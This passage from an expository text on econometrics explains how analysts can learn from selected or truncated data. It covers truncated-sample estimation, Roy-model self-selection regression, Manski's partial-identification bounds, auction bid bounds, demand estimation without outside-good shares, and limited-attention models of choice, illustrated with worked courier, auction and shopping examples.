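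Later job changes provide some of the missing information. A worker who keeps searching while employed moves only for a better offer, so each new wage is a record for that worker. Barlevy (2003), in *Estimating Models of On-the-Job Search using Record Statistics*, used the statistical theory of records to identify the distribution that workers search from without assuming its form. American survey data supported a Pareto distribution but not a lognormal one. This is awkward because the lognormal, unlike the Pareto, can be recovered from accepted wages. The method also cannot recover the part of the distribution that every worker refuses, since those offers never become records.

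### Truncation by an unknown rule

Flinn and Heckman assumed that a case enters the data if its value is above a threshold. *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) allows any rule. In its model, cases come from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, but the analyst sees only those that fall in some set $S$. If the analyst can check whether any given point is in $S$, and $S$ contains at least some fixed share of the distribution, the paper's algorithm recovers the mean and covariances to any accuracy $\varepsilon$. It needs roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations, about as many as it would without truncation. If the analyst does not know $S$, the mean and covariances cannot be recovered even from infinitely many observations.

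The proof uses the overlap between two distributions. Suppose wage offers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $5 and a mean of either $20 or $25. The two curves overlap in an area of 0.62. In the $20 market, we can delete offers at random until the density of the remaining ones is proportional to the lower of the two curves at every wage. This removes mostly low offers. A $15 offer survives 22% of the time, and every offer above $22.50 survives. The same procedure in the $25 market removes mostly high offers. The remaining offers then have the same distribution in both markets. Each market has also lost 38% of its offers, so counting the missing offers would not distinguish the markets either.

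These deletions are random, but $S$ is a fixed set, so Daskalakis and colleagues in effect toss the coin for every possible wage in advance and let $S$ contain the wages that survive. A continuous distribution practically never produces the same wage twice, so the analyst cannot tell from the data when the tossing happened. They prove that if $S$ contains a share $\alpha$ of the cases, no method can guarantee an estimate within $(1-\alpha)/2$ of the true distribution. Distance here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, the limit is 0.19.

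Unrecorded reservation wages can produce the same deletions without a dust-like set of this kind, which may seem irrelevant to how anyone chooses. If reservation wages vary independently of offers, people are more likely to accept higher offers, as in the $20 market. In the $25 market, people with higher offers are more likely to refuse, which can happen when reservation wages rise faster than offers, as they did in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8. An analyst can rule out the $25 market by assuming that a higher offer never makes acceptance less likely, but the data would look the same in both markets.

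Estimation becomes possible again if $S$ is not too complicated. In *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019) assume that $S$ belongs to a known family of sets with a limited *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that sets in the family can divide in every possible way. The family of sets of the form "wages above $r$" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such set contains the lower of two wages without the higher one. If the VC dimension is $V$, about $V/\varepsilon + d^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations are enough, provided the full distribution is normal and $S$ contains at least a known share of it.

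For each candidate normal distribution, their method considers the sets in the family that contain all the observations and finds the one with the lowest probability under that candidate. It then compares how well the candidates fit. A larger set would include regions where the candidate predicts observations but there are none. The method can be very slow, so they also give a faster algorithm for normal distributions whose variables are uncorrelated. This algorithm relies on a different measure of complexity, based on how much of the distribution lies close to the boundary of $S$.

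Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, extended these results to all normal distributions and to some others. They also gave the first method for linear regression with an unknown truncation set, assuming normally distributed explanatory variables. When $S$ is a box or a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), estimating a normal distribution takes time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They cite a result from the same year showing that slightly more complicated sets, such as everything outside a collection of boxes, can require exponentially more time as the desired accuracy increases.

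A courier who accepts any job that pays at least $2 per mile fits this framework, since the accepted jobs form a half-space in pay and distance. But if the decision also depends on an unrecorded rival order, the courier may accept a $14 trip on one day and refuse an identical trip on another. No set of jobs defined by their recorded features can describe that rule, however complicated the set.

Without assumptions about the distribution of cases, an analyst usually can't learn the acceptance rule from accepted cases alone, even when a straight line in two dimensions separates them from the rest. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, showed that a second sample can replace these assumptions. If the accepted cases are jobs people took in one city, the second sample might be all the jobs offered in another, whether or not anyone took them.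 The mix of jobs can differ between the cities, but a type of job that is common in the first must not be extremely rare in the second. The analyst can then learn any rule from a family with a finite VC dimension.

### When only the best outcome is recorded

Sometimes the analyst observes the outside option for other people. In a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy, villagers choose between hunting and fishing, and each does whichever pays them more. A fisher's reservation value is what that person would earn from hunting. Nobody records this number, but the analyst knows what the hunters earn.

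Comparing the two groups' incomes is still misleading. Suppose each occupation would pay $100 on average if everyone did it, with a standard deviation of $10 for hunting and $40 for fishing, and that the two skills are unrelated. Half the villagers fish. The formula for working women's wages implies that fishers earn $131 on average and hunters earn $102. People who would fish badly hunt instead, and even the worst hunters do not earn much less than average.

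However, the records of both occupations rule out the halfway trick. Moving everyone's potential fishing income halfway towards their hunting income would leave their choices the same but change the fishers' recorded earnings.

*What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022) gave the first algorithms for this kind of regression with guarantees on both data and computing time. In its model, each person's outcome under each option is a linear function of that person's features plus an error. If the analyst knows which option each person took, the data and time required are polynomial in the number of options, the number of features and the accuracy. The errors must be independent and normal with a known variance, and each option must be chosen reasonably often. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who gives each patient the treatment they expect to work best.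 An analyst can estimate how well every treatment would work, but needs to know both which treatment each patient received and how well it worked.

In other data, the analyst does not know which option produced the outcome. In Fair and Jaffee's 1972 model of the housing market, an early example, the number of houses sold is the smaller of supply and demand, and the sales figures do not show which. Auction records can be similar if they include the price but not the winner or the losing bids. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that the data still identify the regression weights when the outcome is the highest of the $k$ values and the features are normally distributed. For more than two options, their algorithm had limited accuracy and needed data and time that grew exponentially with a power of $k$.

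In 2024, Gaitonde and Mossel reduced the data requirement to a polynomial, but the computing time was still exponential in $k$, and the exponential part grew with the desired accuracy. In *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (2025), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou made the exponential part independent of the desired accuracy. They used the earlier algorithm to get a rough estimate, then improved it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the data more probable. In November 2026, Zhou's *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* removed the remaining exponential dependence on $k$.

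In Zhou's model, a person with features $X$ would get the outcome

$$Y_i = w_i'X + b_i + \xi_i$$

from option $i$, and the analyst sees only $X$ and the largest $Y_i$. The features are independent standard normal variables, and there are at least as many of them as there are options. The errors $\xi_i$ are normal with a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation, which the analyst must know. The weights and intercepts must not be too large, and the options must be different enough from each other:

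$$|w_i'w_j| \le \min\{\|w_i\|^2, \|w_j\|^2\} - \Delta^2 \quad \text{for } i \ne j,$$

where $\Delta$ is a positive constant and every $w_i$ has a length of at least $\Delta$. This ensures that each option is the best one for some people, namely those whose features strongly match its own weights. Kalavasis and colleagues note that without a separation condition of this sort, the weights are not identifiable at all.

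Under these assumptions, Zhou's algorithm recovers every weight vector and intercept to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability as close to 1 as the analyst likes. If $B$ is the upper limit on the size of the weights and intercepts and $n$ is the number of features, the data and time required are at most about

$$\left(\frac{nk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{poly}(B/\Delta)}.$$

This is polynomial as long as $B/\Delta$ stays fixed, but the exponent can become very large when some options are nearly redundant. The algorithm mainly uses data from people with unusually high outcomes. Each of them probably has features that closely match the weights of one option, so their features cluster around $k$ directions. The algorithm first finds the directions with the largest weights, estimates those weights by least squares, then subtracts the influence of those options to find the rest. It cannot name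 the options, so in Roy's village an analyst might learn that one occupation rewards height and the other rewards strength without learning which is fishing.

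## Bounds that do not assume a distribution

Tobin's likelihood and Heckman's correction fill gaps in the records by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that if an outcome has a known range, an analyst can calculate limits on its average without assuming any distribution, even when some outcomes are missing. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, retells one of the original examples. Researchers interviewed a sample of homeless people and looked for them again six months later to learn what share had found a home, but they could not locate everyone.

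### Worst-case bounds

Suppose couriers accept 70% of the trips an app offers them, and rate each completed trip from 0 to 1. The ratings average 0.6, and we can assume for now that they measure what the trips were worth to the couriers. Nobody rates a refused trip. If $p$ is the share of offers that couriers accept, the average value of all offers is

$$E[v] = p\,E[v \mid \text{accepted}] + (1-p)\,E[v \mid \text{refused}].$$

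The records contain everything on the right except the last average, which must be somewhere between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.42 \;\le\; E[v] \;\le\; 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.72.$$

The distance between the limits is the share of refused offers multiplied by the range of possible values, here 0.3 times 1. The limits are also sharp. For example, if the refused trips were worth 0.27 on average, the overall average would be 0.5 and the log would be the same.

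More ratings would not narrow the bounds. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) argues that this sort of problem, more than small samples, is why social scientists so rarely settle public disputes. New kinds of inference require different data or more knowledge of the population.

According to Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), all inference rests on assumptions, and this includes the worst-case bounds. They assume that values have a known range. If a refused trip could be worth any amount, the average has no upper limit. The bounds also require the app to log refusals. In a truncated log, which contains only accepted trips, $p$ could be anything above zero, and the average could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

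The median of all offers can be bounded without knowing the range of values. If all the refused trips were worth less than the accepted ones, they would fill the bottom 30% of the distribution, and the median would be at the 29th percentile of the accepted values (20/70). If all the refused trips were worth more, the median would be at the 71st percentile (50/70). The median therefore lies between these two percentiles. This works only if couriers accept more than half the offers, much as Powell's estimator needs more than half the households to buy.

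The same reasoning bounds the share of offers worth less than any given amount, but a distribution can satisfy all of these bounds and still contradict the data. Suppose the values of the accepted trips are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then between 23% and 53% of all offers are worth less than 1/3, and between 47% and 77% are worth less than 2/3. A distribution with 50% of offers below 1/3 and 55% below 2/3 satisfies both bounds, but it is impossible because it puts only 5% of offers in the middle third, where accepted trips alone account for 23%. Molinari uses a similar example to show that this can happen even when the bounds are sharp at every point.

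### Adding assumptions one at a time

An analyst who averages the ratings and reports 0.6 assumes that refused trips are worth as much, on average, as accepted ones. A weaker assumption is that they are worth no more on average. The average for refused trips is then at most 0.6, so the overall average is at most $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.60$. The lower limit stays at 0.42 because the refused trips could still be worth nothing.

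Although people tend to refuse bad offers, the assumption may fail because people with good offers may also have good alternatives. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 between wage offers and reservation wages, women refused offers averaging $21.78 and accepted offers averaging $18.22. The couriers' ratings cannot show whether something similar is happening, because the log is compatible with any average for the refused trips.

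Other assumptions make more data usable. Suppose the rival app is down on some days, and on those days couriers accept 90% of offers and rate them 0.55 on average. The worst-case limits on the average value of all trips offered on those days are 0.495 and 0.595. If the outages do not affect this average, it must also fall within the limits for days when the rival app is up, which leaves 0.495 to 0.595. Also assuming that refused trips are worth no more than accepted ones on either kind of day narrows the range to between 0.495 and 0.55.

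The data would contradict the assumption about outages if the limits for the two kinds of day did not overlap, because the average value of the offers must then have changed. A weaker assumption is that trips offered during an outage are worth at least as much on average as those offered on other days, perhaps because stranded customers tip more. The average on ordinary days then lies between 0.42 and 0.595. Molinari recommends adding assumptions in steps like this and reporting how much each one narrows the bounds, so that readers who reject one can use the bounds from the step before.

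Comparing two options is harder than estimating the average outcome of one, because each person who takes one option has no recorded outcome for the other. Suppose everyone's potential income from either occupation in Roy's village is between $0 and $100. The 60% who fish earn $70 on average, and the 40% who hunt earn $50. If everyone fished, average income would be between $42 and $82. If everyone hunted, it would be between $20 and $80. The average advantage of fishing is therefore between −$38 and $62. Molinari notes that worst-case bounds on such a difference always include zero, so without further assumptions the data cannot show which option is better on average.

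Revealed preference limits what the villagers could have earned in the other occupation. If they all chose the occupation that paid them more, the fishers would have earned at most $70 on average from hunting, and the hunters at most $50 from fishing. Either occupation would then pay at most $62 on average if everyone took it up. Fishing's average advantage over hunting would be between −$20 and $42, so even under this assumption the records do not show which occupation would pay the village more.

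### Bids as bounds on values

Auctions are a useful case because each bid gives some information about the bidder's value. In an English auction, bidders call out rising prices until nobody will go higher. The standard theoretical model is the button auction, in which the price rises continuously and each bidder holds down a button until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. If this model holds, each losing bidder's value is the price at which they dropped out. But in real auctions, prices jump, some people bid once and then watch, and others never bid because the price has already passed their limit.

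Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, replaced the button auction model with the assumptions that bidders never bid more than they are willing to pay and never let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. The model is incomplete because it does not predict what anyone will bid. For example, a bidder who values the item at $80 could open at $10 or at $75.

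Suppose three people bid for an item, and each new bid must be at least $5 higher than the last. Ann's highest bid is $40, Ben's is $70, and Carla wins at $75. If nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, it is worth at least $40 to Ann, $70 to Ben and $75 to Carla. Ann or Ben would have had to bid $80 to beat Carla. If nobody lets a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat, the item is worth at most $80 to each of them. Ben's value is therefore between $70 and $80, and Ann's is between $40 and $80. Ann may value the item more than Ben, even though Ben bid more. The bids set no upper limit on Carla's value, because nobody tested how high she would go.

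Haile and Tamer then use many auctions to bound the distribution of bidders' values, assuming also that these values are independent draws from the same distribution. In an auction with two bidders and a negligible minimum increment, the lower of the two values is at least the losing bid, because neither bidder bids above their own value, and at most the winning bid, because the loser would otherwise have kept bidding. If the losing bid is $100 or less in 75% of auctions and the winning bid is $100 or less in 64%, then the lower value is $100 or less in at least 64% and at most 75% of auctions.

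If $F$ is the share of bidders who value the item at $100 or less, both values exceed $100 with probability $(1-F)^2$. This probability must be between 0.25 and 0.36, so

$$0.5 \le 1-F \le 0.6, \qquad 0.4 \le F \le 0.5.$$

With more bidders, every rank gives its own limit, because the lowest bid cannot exceed the lowest value, the second-lowest bid cannot exceed the second-lowest value, and so on. Haile and Tamer take the tightest limit at each price. If the button auction is the right model in the two-bidder example, the loser drops out at exactly their value and the auction ends there. The winning and losing bids are then the same, both percentages are 64%, and the limits meet at $F = 0.4$. The weaker premises therefore give the same answer as the stronger model when that model is true. If the stronger model is false, even in ways that seem minor, its estimate can fall outside the bounds.

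Molinari explains that these bounds are not quite sharp, because they use the distribution of each rank of bid separately and do not account for how bids in the same auction vary together. Andrew Chesher and Adam Rosen found the sharp set in 2017, though computing it involves checking an extremely large number of inequalities.

### Where the two premises fail

The first premise is that bidders do not bid above their value, since any bid might win and such a bid therefore risks a loss. This premise fails if a bidder gets carried away, or if the seller has an accomplice in the room who bids up the price without wanting the item. In either case, the analyst's lower limits on bidders' values are too high.

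The second premise holds only if bidders have a chance to respond to a rival's bid. Haile and Tamer point out that some internet auctions close at a fixed time, so a rival can place a winning bid at the last moment. If Carla had done this, Ben's value could be $200, and the upper limit of $80 would be wrong. The premise can also fail when bidding takes effort. A bidder who has to keep logging in for several days may see a rival's aggressive early bids, conclude that winning is very unlikely, and stop before the price reaches their value. Haile and Tamer consider this a minor concern for their application, the US Forest Service's timber auctions, because every bidder was in the room until the end.

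Bidding records are only a limited check on the premises. If every auction has two bidders, no pattern of bids can contradict them, because the lower value could always have equaled the winning bid. With three bidders, a contradiction is possible if the increment is negligible and all three stop at the same price in every auction, but that price varies across auctions. The two lower values in each auction must then both equal its price, and independent values would not coincide every time.

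Both premises concern what a bidder is willing to pay in this auction, which depends on the outside option. If Ben could buy the same item from a shop for $80, he would stop bidding at $80 even if owning it was worth $200 to him. The bounds would still be right about his willingness to pay, but an analyst could not use them to work out how much he would miss the item if the shop and the auction both closed.

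Some sellers set a reserve price, below which they will not sell. Haile and Tamer note that one then cannot infer anything from the bids about how values are distributed below the reserve. Flinn and Heckman faced the same problem with job offers that every worker refuses.

### Shares of buyers without a count of non-buyers

Economists who study demand for consumer goods often have sales figures for each product but no information about individual buyers. Their standard tool is the BLP model, named after Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes, which treats each product's market share as the result of many people choosing by the softmax rule. One option is the *outside good*, which means buying none of the listed products. To calculate its share, the analyst needs the number of people who could have bought something but did not, which sales figures do not include.

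*Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) cites a survey of 29 articles in leading economics journals that used the model. In 24 of them, the researchers made an ad hoc assumption about the size of the market or the outside share, and only 5 checked how much their results depended on it. Bugni and colleagues instead ask what the analyst can learn knowing only that the outside share lies in some range.

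The simplest version of the model is the plain logit, in which everyone has the same average tastes. Suppose there are two products with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Set the scale of the shocks to 1 and normalise the outside good to zero. The share of people who buy product $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{1 + e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the term for the outside good. The analyst sees only the *inside shares*, which are shares of the people who bought something:

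$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{s_j}{s_1 + s_2} = \frac{e^{v_j}}{e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}}.$$

Adding the same number to both values multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the inside shares do not change. They therefore contain no information about the overall level of the values, but they do fix the difference between them:

$$v_1 - v_2 = \ln\frac{\tilde{s}_1}{\tilde{s}_2}.$$

If the buyers split 60 to 40, the difference is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. To find the level, the analyst also needs the outside share $s_0$:

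$$v_1 = \ln\frac{s_1}{s_0} = \ln \tilde{s}_1 + \ln\frac{1-s_0}{s_0}.$$

| Outside share | First product's value | Second product's value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.51 | −0.92 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | −1.90 | −2.30 | 0.41 |

If the outside share could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the analyst knows that people value the first product more than the second on average, and by how much, but not whether they value either more than buying nothing. They value the first product more than buying nothing if more people choose it than buy nothing, which happens when the outside share is below 37.5%. For the second product, the threshold is 28.6%.

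Every buyer preferred some product to the outside good when they bought, whether buyers are most of the population or a small minority with unusual tastes. The inside shares are the same in both cases. A shop that must drop one of the two products can use the inside shares to decide which, but to learn whether a typical passer-by would miss either product, it needs to count the people who walked past.

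The missing level also affects predictions. Suppose the second product becomes slightly more expensive and some of its buyers leave. In the plain logit, a fraction $s_1/(1-s_2)$ of them switch to the first product. This fraction is 71% if the outside share is 0.2, but only 13% if it is 0.8, because in that case most of those who leave buy nothing.

In the full model, a product's value depends on its features, its price, a constant that is the same for every product, and a demand shock that the analyst does not observe, such as a brand's prestige. Bugni and colleagues show that, in the plain logit, the inside shares can identify the effects of price and other features if these differ enough between products and the analyst has an instrument, meaning something that shifts prices but is unrelated to the demand shocks. The inside shares do not restrict the constant, which could be any number.

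The fixed difference of 0.41 depends on the plain logit. In most applications of the BLP model, people differ in their sensitivity to price. The people who buy something are then less sensitive to price than the population as a whole, and how much less depends on how many people buy nothing. With this variation in tastes, a range of values is generally possible for the effect of price as well as for the constant.

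Researchers often check a result by repeating the estimation with several assumed market sizes. Bugni and colleagues prove that this can miss possible answers, including the true one, when tastes vary. The outside share may differ between markets in ways that no simple rule for market size captures. Their method considers every permitted outside share in every market and keeps the parameter values for which some combination of shares makes the demand shocks average zero, as the model requires.

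### Simulated markets and tuna

Bugni and colleagues first tried the method on 50,000 simulated markets with two products. The true price coefficient, which measures how much a higher price reduces a product's value, was 1. The true constant was −4, and the standard deviation of price sensitivity across people was 0.05. They treated the other parameters as known. The outside share was above 0.8 in every market, with a median of 0.995.

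They then used sales of the 30 most popular tuna products at the supermarket chain Dominick's Finer Foods, in 2,358 markets. Earlier researchers had calculated the outside share by counting everyone who visited the store that week as a potential buyer. This gave outside shares from 0.62 to 0.98, with a median of 0.95.

| What the analyst knows about the outside share | Price coefficient, simulated | Constant, simulated | Price coefficient, tuna | Constant, tuna |
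|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 1 | −4 | 1.03 | −4.19 |
| Its value to within 0.05 | 0.8 to 2.85 | −5 to −1 | 0.9 to 2.75 | −6.5 to −3 |
| A minimum (0.8 simulated, 0.6 tuna) | 0.8 to 2.9 | −5 to 0 | 0.85 to 2.8 | −8 to −1.5 |

The first row contains the true values for the simulation and the standard estimates for tuna. In the other rows, the simulation ranges are approximate identified sets, and the tuna ranges are 90% confidence sets, which also allow for sampling error. The lower limit of −8 is the lowest value the researchers considered.

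Knowing the outside share to within 0.05 narrows the range for the constant but barely changes the range for the price coefficient. A margin of 0.05 is large here because only about 0.5% of people buy something in a typical simulated market, and the margin allows any figure from almost zero to 5.5%. In all four cases, the data ruled out none of the permitted values for how much people differ in price sensitivity. With no information about the outside share, the simulated data also gave no upper limit on the constant within the range considered.

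Some conclusions about tuna still hold when the analyst assumes only a minimum for the outside share. A 1% increase in the leading product's price reduces its sales by between 0.65% and 1.86%, compared with a standard estimate of 0.81%. The analyst can therefore be confident that a higher price reduces sales, but can't tell whether it raises or lowers revenue. When the second-ranked product becomes more expensive, at most 3.8% of the buyers it loses switch to the leading one.

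These ranges are probably too narrow. To keep the computation manageable, Bugni and colleagues fixed the remaining parameters, including each product's average appeal, at estimates they had obtained by treating the calculated outside shares as correct. The ranges therefore rely on some of the information that the method is supposed to do without.

In the plain logit, assuming that the outside share is at least 0.6 is enough to put every tuna product's average value below that of the outside good, whatever the sales figures are. A product has a lower average value than the outside good whenever its share is smaller, and if at least 60% of people buy nothing, no product can have a share above 40%. The outside share depends on who counts as a potential buyer. If the market included only shoppers who walked down the tuna aisle, the outside share would be smaller, and the best-selling product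 might have a higher average value than the outside good.

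## Choices from a set the observer cannot see

The tuna researchers did not know how many shoppers had bought nothing, but they knew which tins were on sale and assumed that every shopper compared all of them. But a shopper who grabs a familiar tin without considering the others has not rejected them. An analyst who doesn't know which options people compared can easily mistake an oversight for a preference, and the standard tests of whether someone's choices are consistent also fail.

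### Two tests of consistency

The simpler test is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Someone who chooses $x$ when they could have had $y$ should never choose $y$ when they could have had $x$. Write $c(S)$ for the option a person chooses from the set $S$. For any two different options, the axiom requires

$$c(S) = x \text{ and } y \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; c(T) \ne y \text{ whenever } x \in T.$$

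In 1967 Sydney Afriat published a test for shoppers who divide a budget among goods whose prices change. Let $q_t$ be the quantities a shopper buys in week $t$, and let $p_t \cdot q_s$ be what week $s$'s purchase would have cost at week $t$'s prices. The shopper passes if there are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of weeks,

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\,(p_t \cdot q_s - p_t \cdot q_t).$$

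Here $U_t$ is the value of week $t$'s purchase and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra dollar that week. Afriat proved that such numbers exist exactly when some utility function, in which more is better, makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford.

Suppose coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2, and a shopper buys one coffee and four teas for $9. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four coffees and one tea, again spending $9. In each week, the other week's purchase would have cost only $6. The test therefore requires $U_2 \le U_1 - 3\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - 3\lambda_2$. Each purchase would have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible, so the shopper fails the test.

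But perhaps the shop had only one packet of coffee left in the first week and one packet of tea left in the second. Then the shopper could not have swapped the two purchases, and someone with stable tastes could have made both. Molinari notes that this line of work, from Samuelson to Afriat and beyond, does not allow for randomness. It also assumes that the shopper could have bought, and considered, everything within the budget.

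An analyst who can assume any hidden shortage or oversight can explain any behaviour. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention* that any choices are then compatible with any ranking, because the person may have noticed only the option they chose each time. For example, someone who has picked tea a thousand times when coffee was also available might prefer coffee but have failed to notice it each time.

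### Unavailable, unnoticed or unrecorded

When the courier took the $14 job, the rival's order could have been missing from the company's account of that choice for three reasons. Another courier might already have taken the order. The courier might have had the rival app closed and never noticed the order. Or the courier might have read the order and passed it up, and the company had no record of this.

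The choice shows that the $14 job was at least as good as the rival's order only if the courier read that order. In that case, a more complete log would give the company the missing information.

The distinction also matters for changing what people choose. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a firm with an unpopular product. The firm needs a better product if customers dislike the current one, or better advertising if they have never noticed it. Neither will help if shops don't stock it. Sales figures can be the same in all three cases.

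In practice, the reasons a person didn't consider an option are often mixed together. In the car insurance study by Barseghyan and colleagues, a customer may not have considered a policy because the sales agent never quoted it or because the customer couldn't afford it.

### What removing an option reveals

Masatlioglu and colleagues showed that a fairly weak assumption about attention makes some preferences visible again. Write $\Gamma(S)$ for the options a person notices when the feasible set is $S$. They call $\Gamma$ an *attention filter* if removing an unnoticed option never affects which options the person notices:

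$$x \notin \Gamma(S) \;\Longrightarrow\; \Gamma(S \setminus x) = \Gamma(S),$$

where $S \setminus x$ is the set $S$ without $x$. Someone who reads only the first page of search results has an attention filter, because the first page stays the same when a result on the second page disappears. So does someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

Suppose a person chooses $x$ from a set, but chooses something else when $y$ is removed. If they had not noticed $y$, removing it would have left them comparing the same options, and they would have chosen $x$ again. So they must have noticed $y$, and since they chose $x$ anyway, they prefer $x$ to $y$.

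Suppose an app lists up to three orders: a pizza, a curry and a bag of groceries. A courier takes the pizza when all three are listed. When only two are listed, the courier takes the pizza over the curry, the curry over the groceries, and the groceries over the pizza. This breaks the weak axiom, because the courier chooses the pizza over the groceries when the curry is also listed, but the groceries over the pizza when it isn't.

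Removing the curry from the full list changes the choice from pizza to groceries, so the courier must have noticed the curry and must prefer the pizza to it. Removing the groceries changes nothing, so the analyst can't tell whether the courier noticed them. Three of the six possible rankings remain.

| Ranking, best first | What the courier must have overlooked |
|---|---|
| Groceries, pizza, curry | The groceries, in the full list and beside the curry |
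| Pizza, groceries, curry | The pizza beside the groceries, and the groceries beside the curry |
| Pizza, curry, groceries | The pizza beside the groceries |

All three put the pizza above the curry, but the groceries could be anywhere.

With only three options, no pattern of choices can contradict the attention filter assumption. Removing an option from a pair leaves only one, so a reversal can only occur when an option is removed from the full list. Every reversal therefore implies a preference for the same option, the one chosen from the full list. With a fourth option, such as flowers, a contradiction is possible. Suppose the courier chooses pizza from pizza, curry and groceries, but switches to groceries when curry is removed. From pizza, curry and flowers, the courier chooses curry, but switches to flowers when pizza is removed. The first reversal implies that the courier prefers pizza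 to curry, and the second implies the opposite. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the model fits a complete set of choices exactly when the preferences inferred from reversals do not form a loop.

The method can also overturn a conclusion that seems safe. In a cereal version of one of their examples, a supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a customer visits only the first. The supermarket puts muesli and oats in the first aisle whenever it has them. Muesli and cornflakes can't share an aisle because their boxes are too big, and granola goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

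When the shop has all four cereals, the customer finds muesli and oats and buys oats. When the muesli sells out, cornflakes take its place, and the customer buys cornflakes. When the oats sell out too, granola takes their place, and the customer buys granola. The first change in choice shows that the customer prefers oats to muesli, and the second shows that they prefer cornflakes to oats, so they prefer cornflakes to muesli. But the customer never buys cornflakes when the shop has muesli, and buys muesli when only muesli and cornflakes are on sale. An analyst who looked only at how often the customer bought each product would get the ranking backwards.

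The assumption can fail on a crowded shelf. Removing a tin that a shopper never noticed may reveal another behind it, and the shopper may switch to that one. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the shopper had seen the first tin and rejected it.

The method also depends entirely on reversals, so it reveals no preferences when someone's choices satisfy the weak axiom. That person may have compared every option or noticed only the ones they chose. In *Completing Incomplete Revealed Preference under Limited Attention*, Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2015) suggest filling such gaps with other methods, as long as the results do not contradict the preferences that reversals reveal.

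Another remedy is to assume that people always notice at least two options. Every choice from a pair then reveals a preference, and these preferences are enough to rank all the options. But this assumption cannot explain the choices of the courier with the pizza, curry and groceries, because the preferences revealed by the three pairs would form a cycle.

In *Limited attention and models of choice*, Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show that many other models of choice are equivalent to special cases of the limited attention model, so passing the test does not show that limited attention explains the choices.

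### Attention as a matter of chance

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person has a fixed ranking but notices each option $a$ with some probability $\gamma(a)$, independently of the others. The person chooses the best option they notice. If they notice none, they end up with a *default*, such as leaving the shop without buying anything. The probabilities of choosing $a$ and of ending up with the default, when the feasible set is $A$, are

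$$P(a \mid A) = \gamma(a)\prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a}\bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr), \qquad P(\text{default} \mid A) = \prod_{b \in A}\bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr),$$

where $b \succ a$ means that the person prefers $b$ to $a$. To choose $a$, the person has to notice it and fail to notice anything better.

Suppose a courier prefers the pizza order to the curry order, but notices the pizza 20% of the time and the curry 90% of the time.

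| Orders listed | Takes the pizza | Takes the curry | Takes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza only | 20% | – | 80% |
| Curry only | – | 90% | 10% |
| Both | 20% | 72% | 8% |

When both orders are listed, the courier takes the curry more than three times as often as the pizza. An analyst who applied the softmax choice rule to that row, with $\sigma$ still at $3, would conclude that the curry order was worth $3.84 more to the courier than the pizza order, although the courier actually prefers the pizza.

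The default makes lists with a single order informative. The courier takes a lone order whenever they notice it, so the first two rows give both attention probabilities directly. Comparing these rows with the third gives the ranking. Adding the pizza reduces the curry's share from 90% to 72%, but adding the curry leaves the pizza's share at 20%. In this model, an added option reduces another's share only if the courier prefers the added one, so the courier must prefer the pizza.

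Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice probabilities uniquely identify both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also show that only this rule makes the effect of removing an option both one-sided in this way and the same in every menu, so an analyst with enough menus can test the model.

### When nobody records the default

An app that logs only accepted orders would not record the last column. When only one order was listed, the log would show it accepted 100% of the time. When both were listed, the log would show the pizza accepted 22% of the time and the curry 78%. A courier who preferred the curry, and noticed it 50% of the time and the pizza 28% of the time, would produce the same split. With two options and no record of the default, the analyst cannot identify the ranking or the attention probabilities.

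Horan (2018) proves in *Random Consideration and Choice* that a third option solves the problem, because choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover everything in the model, including how often the person chose nothing.

Suppose the courier ranks the groceries between the pizza and the curry, and notices them half the time. With all three listed, the courier takes the pizza 20% of the time, the groceries 40% and the curry 36%. Adding the groceries changes the ratio of pizza to curry from 20:72 to 20:36. A log of accepted orders gives the same two ratios.

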